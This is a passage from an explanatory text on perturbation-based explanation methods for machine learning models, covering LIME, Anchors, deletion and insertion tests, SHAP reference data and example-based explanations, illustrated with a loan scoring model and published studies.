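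Suppose each copy of the refused application keeps the values of the features in the rule and sets each other feature to 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. No rule about a single feature reaches 95% precision. The rule "savings = 2 and debt = 1" reaches 100%, because the lender refuses such an applicant at every income from 0 to 3. This precision depends on the values used in the copies. If income could also be 4, precision would fall to 80%, because (4, 2, 1) scores 6 and passes.

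Small differences in how the copies are made can also matter for text. According to *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022), LIME removes every occurrence of a word together, while Anchors treats each occurrence separately and replaces it with the token "UNK". If a review contains "great" twice, LIME measures the effect of removing both, while Anchors often leaves one in place.

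### Local function approximation

Han and colleagues, whose framework covers eight attribution methods, describe all of them as solving the same problem:

*g*\* = the *g* in *G* that minimises the average of ℓ(*f*, *g*, *x*, ξ) over random changes ξ

*G* is a family of simple models, here linear ones, and ℓ measures how badly *g* matches *f* on a changed copy of *x*. Some methods fit *g* to the outputs of *f*, and others fit it to the slopes of *f*. For the refused applicant, the eight methods give three different answers when zero represents "absent".

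| Copies of the instance | What *g* matches | Method | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small random amounts added to each feature | Outputs | C-LIME | (2, 3, −2) |
| Small random amounts added to each feature | Slopes | SmoothGrad | (2, 3, −2) |
| The same, as the amounts shrink to nothing | Slopes | Plain gradient | (2, 3, −2) |
| All features scaled together, from 0% to 100% | Slopes | Integrated gradients | (3, 3, −2) |
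| The same, using only scales just below 100% | Slopes | Gradient × input | (6, 6, −2) |
| One feature switched off at a time | Outputs | Occlusion | (6, 6, −2) |
| Random on/off masks, all weighted equally | Outputs | LIME with a very large σ | (3, 3, −2) |
| Random on/off masks, weighted by a rule from game theory | Outputs | KernelSHAP | (3, 3, −2) |

Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation do not fit the framework.

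The paper's "no free lunch" theorem, that an explanation accurate on one set of copies must fail on another, also gives a lower bound on the error. Let *d* be the smallest worst-case error that any model in *G* can achieve over all possible inputs. On some set of copies, the explanation's worst error is at least *d*. The proof constructs such a set by including the input where the explanation's error is largest.

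In the loan model, for example, the gradient correctly predicts that one more unit of income adds 2 points. But it predicts a score of −8 for an applicant with neither income nor savings, when the true score is −2. The fit to equally weighted masks predicts −3.5 for that applicant, which is much closer. However, it attributes 3 points to 3 units of income, which implies 1 point per unit instead of 2.

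To choose between methods, Han and colleagues propose checking whether each one recovers a model that is already linear. If the score were 2 × income and the income were 3, C-LIME and SmoothGrad would return the weight, 2, while occlusion and LIME would return 2 × 3 = 6. For continuous features, the researchers therefore recommend methods that add noise, though they note that a small change to the formula for on/off methods would also recover the weight in this case. This criterion favours methods that show how the score would respond to a raise, although 6 is the correct answer for someone asking how much of the score would be lost without an income.

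### Sampling noise and the cost of many runs

When a method draws its copies at random, two runs can produce different explanations. Suppose LIME drew only four copies of the loan application. If it drew the complete application and the three copies with one feature off, the fit would give (6, 6, −2). If it drew the empty application and the three copies with one feature on, the fit would give (0, 0, −2).

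Running every mask would remove this noise, but an image has too many possible masks. Petsiuk and colleagues found that LIME's code was set to draw 1,000. Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives distant copies little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disagrees, arguing that fitting the linear model involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The distance weights may even increase the noise, since a small σ leaves only a few copies with much weight. Han and colleagues add that, as far as they know, LIME implementations do not set aside copies to test the fit, so the linear model can overfit the copies it is fitted to.

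Drawing more copies reduces the noise but requires more runs of the model. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another, and some maps were still noisy. In 2016, LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree model from 5,000 copies, but about 10 minutes to explain each prediction of Google's Inception image network.

Language models make each run slower. Yu and colleagues found that Anchors took an average of 513 seconds to explain how the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 classified the sentiment of a short film review. They cut this to 59 seconds by storing partial rules from earlier explanations. When a similar review arrives, their software adapts a stored rule by swapping in the closest matching words, for example "nice" for "best", and continues the search. The resulting rules were as precise as the originals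 but longer, at 5.4 words instead of 4.3. For the small, fast models in the same study, the method was only about twice as fast.

### Copies unlike the training data

The main weakness of all these methods is that a model can behave differently on artificial copies than on real data. If a network was trained on ordinary photographs without grey rectangles, its output on a copy that contains one may reflect the rectangle as much as the missing content. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region on a plain background, which a classifier may label a balloon.

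A filler that looks neutral to people may carry information for the model. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested image networks on pictures made entirely of filler, such as a single colour or random noise. For most fillers, the networks still confidently predicted a class.

A filler can also cause an explanation to miss real evidence. *Explaining by Removing* used a network that recognises handwritten digits, drawn in white on black. The black gap at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9. But black pixels have the value zero, so "removing" them by setting them to zero changes nothing, and the gap gets no attribution.

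Deleting words from text often breaks sentences. It can also leave a fluent sentence with a different meaning, as when "not" is deleted from "not good". *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* describes the objection that a model's predictions on such fragments are unlikely to follow the same reasoning as its prediction on the whole text.

For tabular data, Carrillo and colleagues criticise methods that change one column and hold the rest fixed, because these methods create rows that hardly ever occur when features are correlated. Changing only the age on a loan application, for instance, could produce a 19-year-old with 25 years of employment. The model will return a score for this applicant, but there are no similar real applications to check it against.

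### More realistic copies and what they cost

For images, an early remedy was to blur a region instead of greying it out. Blurring avoids sharp artificial edges but removes less information. A mountain remains recognisable after blurring, and Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can usually fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings.

A generative model can also fill the gap with plausible content, which is called *inpainting*. For text, ReAGent uses a second language model, RoBERTa, to propose replacement words that keep the sentence fluent. Both approaches require extra computation and make the explanation depend on the second model's predictions. Realistic filling can also restore the information that was supposed to be removed. If half of a dog remains visible, the most plausible content for the gap is the other half. In the handwritten-digit experiment, removing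 any single pixel had almost no effect when missing pixels were treated realistically, because the pixel's value could be predicted from its neighbours.

Picard and colleagues measured this trade-off. They judged how much information a filler removes by how far the network's logits fall, and how realistic a copy is by how close its internal representation is to that of a known image. None of the existing fillers they tested, including inpainting, did well on both measures. They proposed using an artificial image computed so that the network's second-to-last layer outputs zeros. This achieved a better balance, but the image has to be recomputed for every model.

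Transformers can process an input with some tokens left out entirely, so no filler is needed, although a model trained on complete inputs may still be affected by the gaps. *Soft perturbation* randomly masks tokens according to their scores. This is less drastic than removing all the top-ranked tokens, but the masked tokens still become vectors of zeros.

The most thorough remedy is to train models to handle missing features. *Explaining by Removing* did this for a census dataset with 12 features by training a separate model for each of the 4,096 possible subsets. The drawback is that the explanation no longer concerns only the original model. If a lender retrains its model without savings, the new model may rely more on income. Its accuracy would then show how well other features can replace savings, not how much the original model used them.

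A version that needs less compute trains one additional model, called a *surrogate*, to imitate the original's outputs when features are missing. In the census experiment, the surrogate came closest on average to the separately trained models, but it occasionally made large errors. KernelSHAP uses another common approach, averaging over replacement values from reference data.

### Deletion and insertion tests

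The most popular tests of whether an attribution is faithful also run the model on perturbed copies. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two. The *deletion* test removes pixels in order of their attribution, highest first, and plots the probability of the predicted class. If the highest-ranked pixels matter most to the prediction, the curve drops quickly and the area under it is small. The *insertion* test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better.

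RISE had the best score on both tests on 224-pixel photographs from ImageNet. With the ResNet50 network, its deletion score was 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for the sliding square. Its insertion score was 0.727, against 0.662 to 0.694 for the others. The deletion result is less impressive than it looks, because the test blacks out pixels and RISE also computes its maps from copies with darkened pixels.

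*Explaining by Removing* shows how much this can matter. The researchers computed two sets of explanations for 100 handwritten digits, differing only in how they removed pixels, and ran the deletion test in two ways. They measured the model's error, so a higher score is better here.

| How the test removes pixels | Explanations computed with zeros | Explanations computed with a surrogate model |
|---|---|---|
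| Sets them to zero | 10.29 | 4.44 |
| Uses the surrogate model | 0.47 | 3.15 |

Each set of explanations scores best when the test removes pixels the same way the explanation method did. Han and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that predicts life expectancy. Occlusion, LIME and integrated gradients did best when the test replaced features with zeros, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it added random noise.

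Picard and colleagues prove that the problem arises even for a linear model. Setting a feature to zero removes its weight times its value from the output, so the test favours methods that rank features by that product, including occlusion and gradient × input. Adding the same kind of noise to every feature makes only the weight matter, so methods that report slopes rank highest. In their experiments with ResNet50, more than 15 attribution methods changed rank on the deletion test when the filler changed. Someone promoting a method could therefore choose a filler that improves its ranking.

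The insertion test begins with an image that is all filler. Its ranking was much more stable across 11 fillers, but unfortunately this was because about 80% of the final score accumulated while the images were still far from realistic. The test mainly rewards methods that quickly restore something the network can recognise. Deletion gets most of its score from fairly realistic images, but its ranking is unstable.

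AttnLRP and CP-LRP beat integrated gradients on removal-order scores, which come from tests of this type and so also depend on how the researchers removed tokens. In a more recent example, *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) hides image regions with noise fitted to each picture to keep the copies realistic. Its maps beat occlusion on both deletion and insertion, but the test used the same fitted noise as the method.

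Other metrics share this difficulty. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their metrics into 41 groups, but found no agreed standard. An online catalogue from DFKI, the German AI research centre where they work, describes one influential group of metrics that alter some features and check whether the change in output matches those features' attributions. Several of these metrics set the altered features to zero.

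Testing with more than one filler shows whether a ranking depends on the filler. *READ* (2026), which explains the predictions of video models, runs deletion and insertion twice, once replacing the removed regions with the clip's average and once leaving them out of the input. However, even a result that holds for every filler concerns only the model's output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that an altered image may lead to the same prediction through different internal computations, and reports that completely black inputs can produce high confidence. A map can therefore score well if it highlights pixels that are enough to trigger a prediction, even if the model reached its original prediction another way.

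## How reference data determine a Shapley explanation

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) fills the gaps in its perturbed copies with values from reference data. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in 2017, and it has become the standard choice for models that use tabular data, such as credit records. It uses a rule from game theory to divide the difference between two outputs among the features, and the reference data determine how large that difference is.

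### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share the winnings of a group among its members. Let *v*(*S*) be the payoff that a group *S* of players can obtain together, with nothing for an empty group. When player *i* joins, the payoff changes by *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*), the player's *marginal contribution*. This amount can depend on who joined earlier, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order of joining. For *d* players the result is

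φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! × (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every group *S* without player *i*, and |*S*| is the number of players in *S*. The factorial fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the payoff of the full group.
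- *Symmetry*: two players who always contribute the same amount get equal shares.
- *Dummy*: a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing.
- *Linearity*: if the payoffs of one game are a weighted sum of the payoffs of two others, so are the shares.

Linearity is the least obviously fair of these axioms. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without linearity, other rules for dividing credit would also satisfy the remaining axioms.

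SHAP explains a prediction by treating the features as players in a game. The payoff of a set of features is the model's output when only those features keep the instance's values, minus its output when no features keep them.

### One refusal against two references

The loan model scores an application as income × savings − 2 × debt. The lender refuses the applicant (3, 2, 1), who scores 4. With a single reference input, each copy takes some values from this applicant and the rest from the reference. The table gives the scores for all eight copies, first with the all-zero application as the reference and then with the approved applicant, (2, 4, 0).

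| Values taken from the refused applicant | Score with the rest set to zero | Score with the rest from the approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 |
| Income | 0 | 12 |
| Savings | 0 | 4 |
| Debt | −2 | 6 |
| Income and savings | 6 | 6 |
| Income and debt | −2 | 10 |
| Savings and debt | −2 | 2 |
| All three | 4 | 4 |

With a reference of zero, income contributes nothing if it is added before savings and 6 points if it is added after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so income's contribution averages 3. Savings also average 3 for the same reason, and debt always subtracts 2. The attribution is (3, 3, −2), which adds up to 4.

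With the approved applicant as the reference, income adds 4 points if it joins before savings and 2 if it joins after, an average of 3. Savings subtract 4 points if they join before income and 6 if they join after, an average of −5. Debt again subtracts 2, so the attribution is (3, −5, −2). Integrated gradients gave the same numbers as the Shapley calculation for both references.

The attribution for savings changes from +3 to −5 because the reference changed from zero to the approved applicant. An applicant who received only the attribution against zero might conclude that savings were no obstacle to approval, although savings account for most of the gap to the approved applicant.

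### Marginal, conditional and uniform filling

When the reference is a whole dataset, a method runs the model on each copy with many replacement values and averages the outputs. Methods differ in how they choose those values. If a copy keeps only the refused applicant's income of 3, *marginal* filling takes savings and debt from any randomly chosen applicant in the reference data. *Conditional* filling takes them only from applicants who also have an income of 3. *Uniform* filling treats every level of savings in the possible range as equally likely, regardless of how common it is.

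*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) uses two small hiring models for a moving company to show how much the choice of reference data matters. Each model takes two inputs, whether an applicant is male and whether the applicant lifts well, and returns 1 for "hire" or 0 for "no hire". The first model returns 1 for every man, regardless of lifting ability. The second returns 1 only for men who lift well. Of the applicants in the data, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women, none of whom lift well.

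A man who lifts well gets a 1 from both models. Four published methods, all computed exactly, explain his score as follows.

| Method | How it fills absent features | "Hire all men": male | "Hire all men": lifting | "Hire men who lift well": male | "Hire men who lift well": lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP as first defined | Conditional | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| KernelSHAP | Marginal | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
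| QII | Marginal, drawing each feature separately | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| IME | Uniform | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The model that hires all men has an average output of 0.9 and an output of 1 for this applicant, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.1 between his features. Everyone in the data who lifts well is male, so knowing that an applicant lifts well raises the expected output to 1, just as knowing that he is male does. Whichever feature is added first gets the whole 0.1, so each gets 0.05 when SHAP averages over both orders. An auditor would conclude from this explanation that the model weighs sex and lifting equally, although it uses only sex. KernelSHAP avoids this error because it samples sex independently of lifting ability.

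For the other model, KernelSHAP gives lifting nine times as much credit as being male, although the model requires both and treats them identically. This is because 90% of applicants in the data are male but only half lift well. Merrick and Taly regard the uneven credit as an artefact of the input distribution. That is correct if the aim is to describe the hiring rule, but the uneven credit is reasonable if the aim is to explain what distinguishes this man from the other applicants.

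Every method in the table satisfies the Shapley axioms, because the axioms apply to the game, not to the model. In the conditional game, lifting changes the expected output, so it is not a dummy player. Merrick and Taly prove that a feature that cannot affect the model's output always gets zero if the method draws its references from the same distribution for every set of features. Their result does not cover conditional filling, where the distribution depends on the set.

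There is still a case for conditional filling, because it can assign credit to a feature that the model never uses but that predicts one it does use. Kumar and colleagues cite Adler and colleagues, who want an audit to detect such indirect influence, as when a lender uses neighbourhood as a proxy for race.

However, it requires estimating, for every subset of present features, how the absent ones vary, and its result depends on which columns the analyst counts as features. Suppose the payoff is 6 when income and savings are both known and 0 when only one of them is. Income and savings then get 3 each. If the lender adds a column with the same savings in another currency, income's share rises to 4 and the two savings columns get 1 each, even if the model's predictions for real applicants stay the same.

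Marginal filling produces unrealistic copies. Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminate on real data but not on the copies that KernelSHAP uses. The problem also arises without intent to deceive. In *RelShap*, Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) give the example of a rejected loan applicant aged 35 whose record also contains a life stage, "middle", which is determined by age. KernelSHAP combined the age of 35 with the life stage "older" from another applicant and ranked life stage as the most important feature, with an attribution of 0.23. When the researchers allowed only combinations consistent with the database, life stage got exactly zero and age ranked first. They used every subset and every reference row in both calculations, so sampling cannot explain the change.

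*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) argues that no way of filling is better in general. Marginal filling suits an audit of what a model has learned, where it may not matter that some copies describe impossible people, such as teenage grandmothers. Conditional filling suits a check on how the model performs on realistic data. Someone planning an intervention needs a third kind, which accounts for the causal effects of changing one feature on the others. In Watson's experiment with a diabetes model, total cholesterol received fairly large attributions under marginal filling and almost none under the other two, because it overlaps strongly with the other cholesterol measurements.

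### How KernelSHAP calculates the values

The Shapley formula needs a payoff for every subset of features, and each payoff needs a run of the model for every reference row. KernelSHAP reduces this to a regression like LIME's on the average outputs for on/off masks. The weight of a mask with the features *S* switched on is

π(*S*) = (*d* − 1) / [*C*(*d*, |*S*|) × |*S*| × (*d* − |*S*|)]

Here *C*(*d*, |*S*|) is the number of subsets of size |*S*|. With ten features, a mask with one feature on has 70 times the weight of a mask with five on. KernelSHAP also forces the linear model to match the output exactly when all features are on and when all are off. If the regression includes every subset, its coefficients are the Shapley values.

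With more features, the regression has to use a sample of the feature subsets. Merrick and Taly knew of no proof that the sampled regression is right on average, but they saw no sign of bias, and small samples worked well in practice.

The name SHAP can refer to more than one kind of filling. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional filling. But as Kumar and colleagues point out, the KernelSHAP algorithm estimates them by assuming that features are independent, so it computes the marginal version. TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for models built from decision trees, exists in both versions. If a report describes its results only as "SHAP values", readers can't tell which kind of filling was used, and in the mover example that determines whether lifting gets any credit.

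### An attribution as an average over single references

Merrick and Taly's main theoretical result is that a Shapley attribution computed from many references is the average of the attributions computed from each reference separately. The proof is short. For a single reference *r*, let *v*_r(*S*) be the model's output when the features in *S* come from the instance and the rest come from *r*, minus *f*(*r*). With many references, the payoff *v*(*S*) is the average of *v*_r(*S*) over all of them. By linearity, the shares in an average of games are the average of the shares, so

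φ(*v*) = average over *r* of φ(*v*_r)

This covers uniform filling and marginal filling, including QII's version, but not conditional filling, which uses different references for different subsets.

If the reference data in the loan example consist of the all-zero application and the approved applicant, the attribution is the average of (3, 3, −2) and (3, −5, −2), which is (3, −1, −2). These values sum to 0 because the refused applicant's score of 4 equals the average of the references' scores, 0 and 8. Savings now appear least important, although their attribution ties for the largest in magnitude against the all-zero application and is the largest against the approved applicant.

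The result also provides a measure of uncertainty. If someone computes attributions from *N* randomly drawn references, the usual formula for the error of a mean gives a 95% confidence interval:

mean attribution ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the single-reference attributions) / √*N*

No further runs of the model are necessary.

### Bike rentals, incomes and loans

Merrick and Taly propose that people choose references to match their question instead of leaving the choice to the software. For instance, to explain why an automatic grader gave an essay a B+, they would compare it with essays that received an A−, not with all essays. They tested the idea by explaining one prediction from each of three models built from decision trees with five features.

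A model predicted 210 bike rentals for 9 p.m., compared with an average prediction of 151. With the whole dataset as the reference, the Shapley explanation attributed 47 of the difference to temperature and only 3 to the hour of day. But when the prediction was compared with one reference at a time, the hour had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of comparisons. Its attribution was large and positive for some references and large and negative for others, so the average was close to zero. The researchers grouped references that led to similar attributions. The hour's attribution was +140 relative to a group with an average prediction of 28 rentals, and −247 relative to a group with an average of 375. Rentals at 9 p.m. are presumably higher than in the middle of the night and lower than at rush hour, which would explain the opposite signs.

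For the bike model, 100 references were too few to determine even the sign of the hour's attribution. A random sample of that size, the most that the official KernelSHAP software accepted without a warning, gave an attribution of −10, with a confidence interval from −36 to 15. Using the full test set narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1.

Another model estimated the probability that a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and it gave a low score to someone with a high level of education. Under uniform filling, capital gains received an attribution of −0.79, and every other feature received between −0.03 and 0.04. This person had no capital gains, but neither did over 90% of the people in the data. Uniform filling almost never draws exactly zero, so it compared the person with a population in which nearly everybody had capital gains. Marginal filling reduced the attribution for capital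 gains to −0.03 and made marital status the largest factor, at −0.10. Uniform filling has this weakness even though it was the only method in the mover table that gave the intuitively right shares for both models.

The last model was trained on data from the lending platform Lending Club to predict whether a borrower would default. It gave a high-income applicant a score of 0.28, high enough for a refusal. The researchers explained the score by comparing the applicant first with all applications and then with only the accepted ones.

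| Factor | Attribution against all applications | Attribution against accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Average score of the references | 0.14 | 0.05 |

When the applicant is compared with all applications, their credit score, income and debt ratio appear to have played no part, but compared with accepted applications, these features together contribute 0.07. Some of this increase arises because the model gives accepted applicants lower scores, which leaves a larger difference to divide among the features. The shares also changed, with recently opened accounts falling from about three quarters of the total to half. American credit rules let lenders make much the same choice of comparison.

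The choice of reference does not always affect an explanation's test scores. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) applies Shapley values to neural networks that simulate physical systems. On two problems, it found no meaningful difference in measured faithfulness between using zero as the reference and using each sample's own average. But each version had its own target values to match, so both could be equally faithful and still give different attributions.

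### Why this output rather than the average?

Kumar and colleagues interpret ordinary SHAP values as answers to the question "Why *f*(*x*) rather than E(*f*(*x*))?", where E(*f*(*x*)) is the model's average output. They draw on research that found people usually ask for an explanation when they expected something else to happen. The average output is a poor stand-in for what people expected, because it may not be the output for any actual case. In the loan example with two references, the references score 0 and 8, so the average is 4. The refused applicant also scores 4, so the difference SHAP would explain is zero.

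Merrick and Taly replace the average with a chosen set of real cases as references. Kumar and colleagues accept that this makes the contrast more specific, but they object that Shapley values average over every order of adding features, while people select the few contrasts that matter to them. They also object that Shapley values are poorly suited to models that multiply features. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its own value. The loan model behaves similarly against the zero reference. An applicant with an income of 6 and savings of 1 would get 3 points for each feature, the same as the applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 2.

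People also can't tell from an attribution what to change. Kumar and colleagues use a model with one feature, *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)². In the population, *x* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average output is 0. For a person with *x* = 1, the output is 2, so *x* gets an attribution of +2. Despite the positive attribution, raising *x* would lower the output, because 2 is already the maximum.

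Even with a desirable reference, a feature's attribution can differ from the effect of changing that feature. With the approved applicant as the reference, the refused applicant's savings have an attribution of −5. Raising those savings from 2 to 4, with income and debt unchanged, would increase the score by 6 points, from 4 to 10. The 5 is the average of this increase and the 4-point increase that the same change would produce at the approved applicant's income.

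Watson keeps the Shapley formula and focuses on how to choose the reference data. The person seeking an explanation specifies which outcomes to compare with, which features to hold fixed and how the others may vary. These choices define a *relevant subspace*, the set of cases worth comparing with. Watson's procedure computes attributions for several candidate sets and selects the set that best supports the person's decision, given their beliefs and goals.

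In one experiment on German credit data, the model approved applicants with a predicted chance of success of at least 0.74, and the average prediction was 0.70. Watson looked at 189 unsuccessful applicants with predictions between 0.70 and 0.74. Each applicant's ordinary SHAP values added up to the difference between their prediction and the average, which was at most 0.04. The values therefore explained why these applicants had done slightly better than average, but the applicants would want to know why they had been refused.

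Watson imagined one of them, with a prediction of 0.73, as a woman called Ruth who wants to buy a house quickly. The new references were successful applicants with similar demographic characteristics. On the model's logit scale, the size of the requested loan now counted slightly in Ruth's favour (+0.06), while its length counted against her (−0.12). Her age counted against her even more (−0.17), but she cannot change it. The loan was about twice as long as the references' average, which suggests asking for a shorter one. By Kumar and colleagues' argument, the lender would still have to run the model on the changed application to find out whether it passes.

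In Watson's diabetes experiment, two imaginary patients had identical medical data, but one did not want to give up carbohydrates and the other did not want to give up fat. Watson used different references for the two patients. The first patient's attributions were 95 for body mass index and 29 for blood pressure, while the second's were 43 and 67. The model was the same for both, so someone who read the two explanations without their references could easily think one was wrong.

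This flexibility creates a risk that people will search for references until they get the explanation they want. Watson replies that there may be no cases that fit the requested description, that a description that fits only a few will give unstable results, and that people should state their choices openly so that others can challenge them. The last reply seems the most important, because a large and legitimate reference group can still favour one side. Watson trained a model to imitate COMPAS, an American system that predicts reoffending, and examined the people it rated as the highest risks. The gap between Black and white defendants in the attribution for race was significantly larger when the references were young, low-risk defendants with at least one previous offence than when they were all defendants. The system's maker and a critic would have reason to prefer different references,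 and both could defend their choice.

### Differences between runs

Even if everyone agrees on the comparison population, SHAP software usually uses only a sample of it. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how explanations change when only this sample changes. They kept each trained model and input fixed, computed the explanation five times with a new sample of 100 reference rows each time, a size often used in the official SHAP tutorials, and compared every pair of results. The study covered five types of model and four datasets on credit, income and diabetes.

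In one case, a model assigned a German loan applicant a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk. One run listed the amount of credit, the number of existing credits and the length of the loan as the most important features. Another listed savings, checking account status and credit history instead. No feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs, and the number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh.

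This applicant was an extreme case. For a typical applicant in the same dataset, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs. With the same type of model, a transformer for tabular data, the most important feature differed between the five runs for 8% of the German applicants and 11% of the diabetes patients. But on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about borrowers who fall seriously behind on payments, it differed for 68% of 9,000 people.

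The attributions changed little in size, but when several features have similar scores, a small fluctuation is enough to reorder them. A measure of the numerical distance between two explanations can therefore make them look stable even when the ranking changes. This matters to a lender who has to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, confident predictions sometimes had less stable rankings than uncertain ones.

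Larger reference samples make the top-ranked features more consistent. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three features fell from 49% with 100 reference rows to 19% with 1,600. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training rows reduced it to about zero. On the German credit data, roughly 9–13% of pairs for the two neural models still disagreed with all 790 training rows. The 16 features in that dataset form 65,536 subsets, and KernelSHAP sampled only about a thousand of them, so the remaining variation may come from the choice of subsets. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not fully separate the effect of sampling subsets from that of sampling reference rows. On Give Me Some Credit, however, the 1,024 subsets allowed were enough to cover every combination of the ten features, so the reference rows are the likely cause of the variation there.

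The main obstacle is computing time. One set of explanations for the 9,000 borrowers, with 100 reference rows, took about 24 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

Clustering the training data and using the cluster centres as references can give stable results with less computation. This greatly reduced the differences between runs, but the explanations often differed from those based on the full training data. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons when the references were cluster centres, compared with 6% for random samples and 16% for *Compress then explain*, a method that selects a more representative sample of real rows.

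Hwang and colleagues do not simply call this an error, because a different set of references defines a different comparison. The cluster centres in their study need not be real applicants, but a lender that saw the same ranking in every run could easily mistake it for an accurate comparison with its actual customers. The researchers recommend repeating the calculation and reporting how much the rankings vary. Merrick and Taly's confidence intervals provide some of the same information from a single run.

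### Effects on people who review cases

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, examined whether the choice of references affects the people who use the explanations. Several of the researchers work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. The 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on health, credit, income and fraud. They saw the model's score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four largest attributions with short written reasons. They then decided whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

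The study compared eight ways to represent absent features:

- a fixed reference of zero;
- a fixed reference of average values;
- uniform filling;
- marginal filling;
- marginal filling with each feature drawn separately, as in QII;
- conditional filling;
- values from a counterfactual of the instance;
- values from cases whose outputs fall in a chosen range.

None of the eight reliably made participants more accurate than they were without an explanation. The estimated odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, and the estimates were uncertain enough that modest effects in either direction remain possible. Confidence did rise, with the odds of a higher rating 1.58 times as high with conditional filling, 1.55 times with counterfactual values and 1.49 times with average values. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations like these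 may encourage *automation bias*, an excessive reliance on a system's output.

Participants found the QII version of marginal filling the clearest and the fixed zero reference the most confusing. They also tended to be confused by references in a chosen output range, which is a problem for Merrick and Taly and for Watson because this method comes closest to what they recommend. It nevertheless gave the most concentrated explanations and the best score on the insertion test (0.95, against 0.75 for marginal filling). The screen looked the same for every method, so participants probably did not know which cases the attributions compared the instance with. The study therefore does not test how people respond to a comparison they have chosen themselves.

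None of the standard measures of explanation quality was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although many researchers assume such explanations are easier to understand.

To produce all eight kinds quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the Shapley values. The top feature in these predictions matched the one from a full KernelSHAP calculation 80–90% of the time for most methods, but only 63% of the time for conditional filling and 53% for counterfactual values. Those two methods also raised confidence the most, so some of the increase may have come from explanations with the wrong top feature.

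## Explanations that point to other examples

SHAP compares an application with other inputs but reports only a list of numbers. Other methods show the user an example, such as a past applicant who got the same decision or a changed version of the application that would have been approved. Software constructs some of these examples. Others come straight from the data, and *Natural Example-Based Explainability* calls those "natural".

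| Explanation | Source of the example | How the method chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar case | Training data | Closest to the instance |
| Nearest unlike neighbour | Training data | Closest to the instance with a different output |
| Semi-factual | Training data or constructed | Far from the instance but with the same output |
| Counterfactual | Usually constructed | Smallest change that produces a different output |
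| Prototypes and criticisms | Training data | Typical examples, and examples that the typical ones represent badly |
| Influential example | Training data | Largest estimated effect on the prediction if training had left it out |
| Concept | Collected by the user | Shares a property, such as stripes, that random examples lack |

### Similar cases and near misses

Software finds similar cases by measuring the distance from the instance to each training example and returning the closest few. If it measures distance between raw features, the result describes the data more than the model. Caruana and colleagues therefore compared the values in a neural network's last hidden layer, and a method called COLE compares attributions. Comparing attributions can match very different cases. For example, with the all-zero application as the reference, the refused applicant, (3, 2, 1), has the Shapley attribution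 (3, 3, −2). Someone with twice the income and half the savings, (6, 1, 1), has the same attribution, so the distance between the two attributions is zero.

The user also has to guess what makes two cases similar. Someone who sees two round, red objects may think the colour matters when the network relies on the shape. Unless the software checks that the outputs match, the closest case may have a different output from the instance, which is confusing if the example is supposed to support the decision.

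A *nearest unlike neighbour* is the closest example with a different output. If (2, 4, 0) is the only approved application in the lender's records, it is the refused applicant's nearest unlike neighbour. It is a real application, but it has twice the savings, no debt and a lower income, so it doesn't show which of these differences the applicant would need to be approved.

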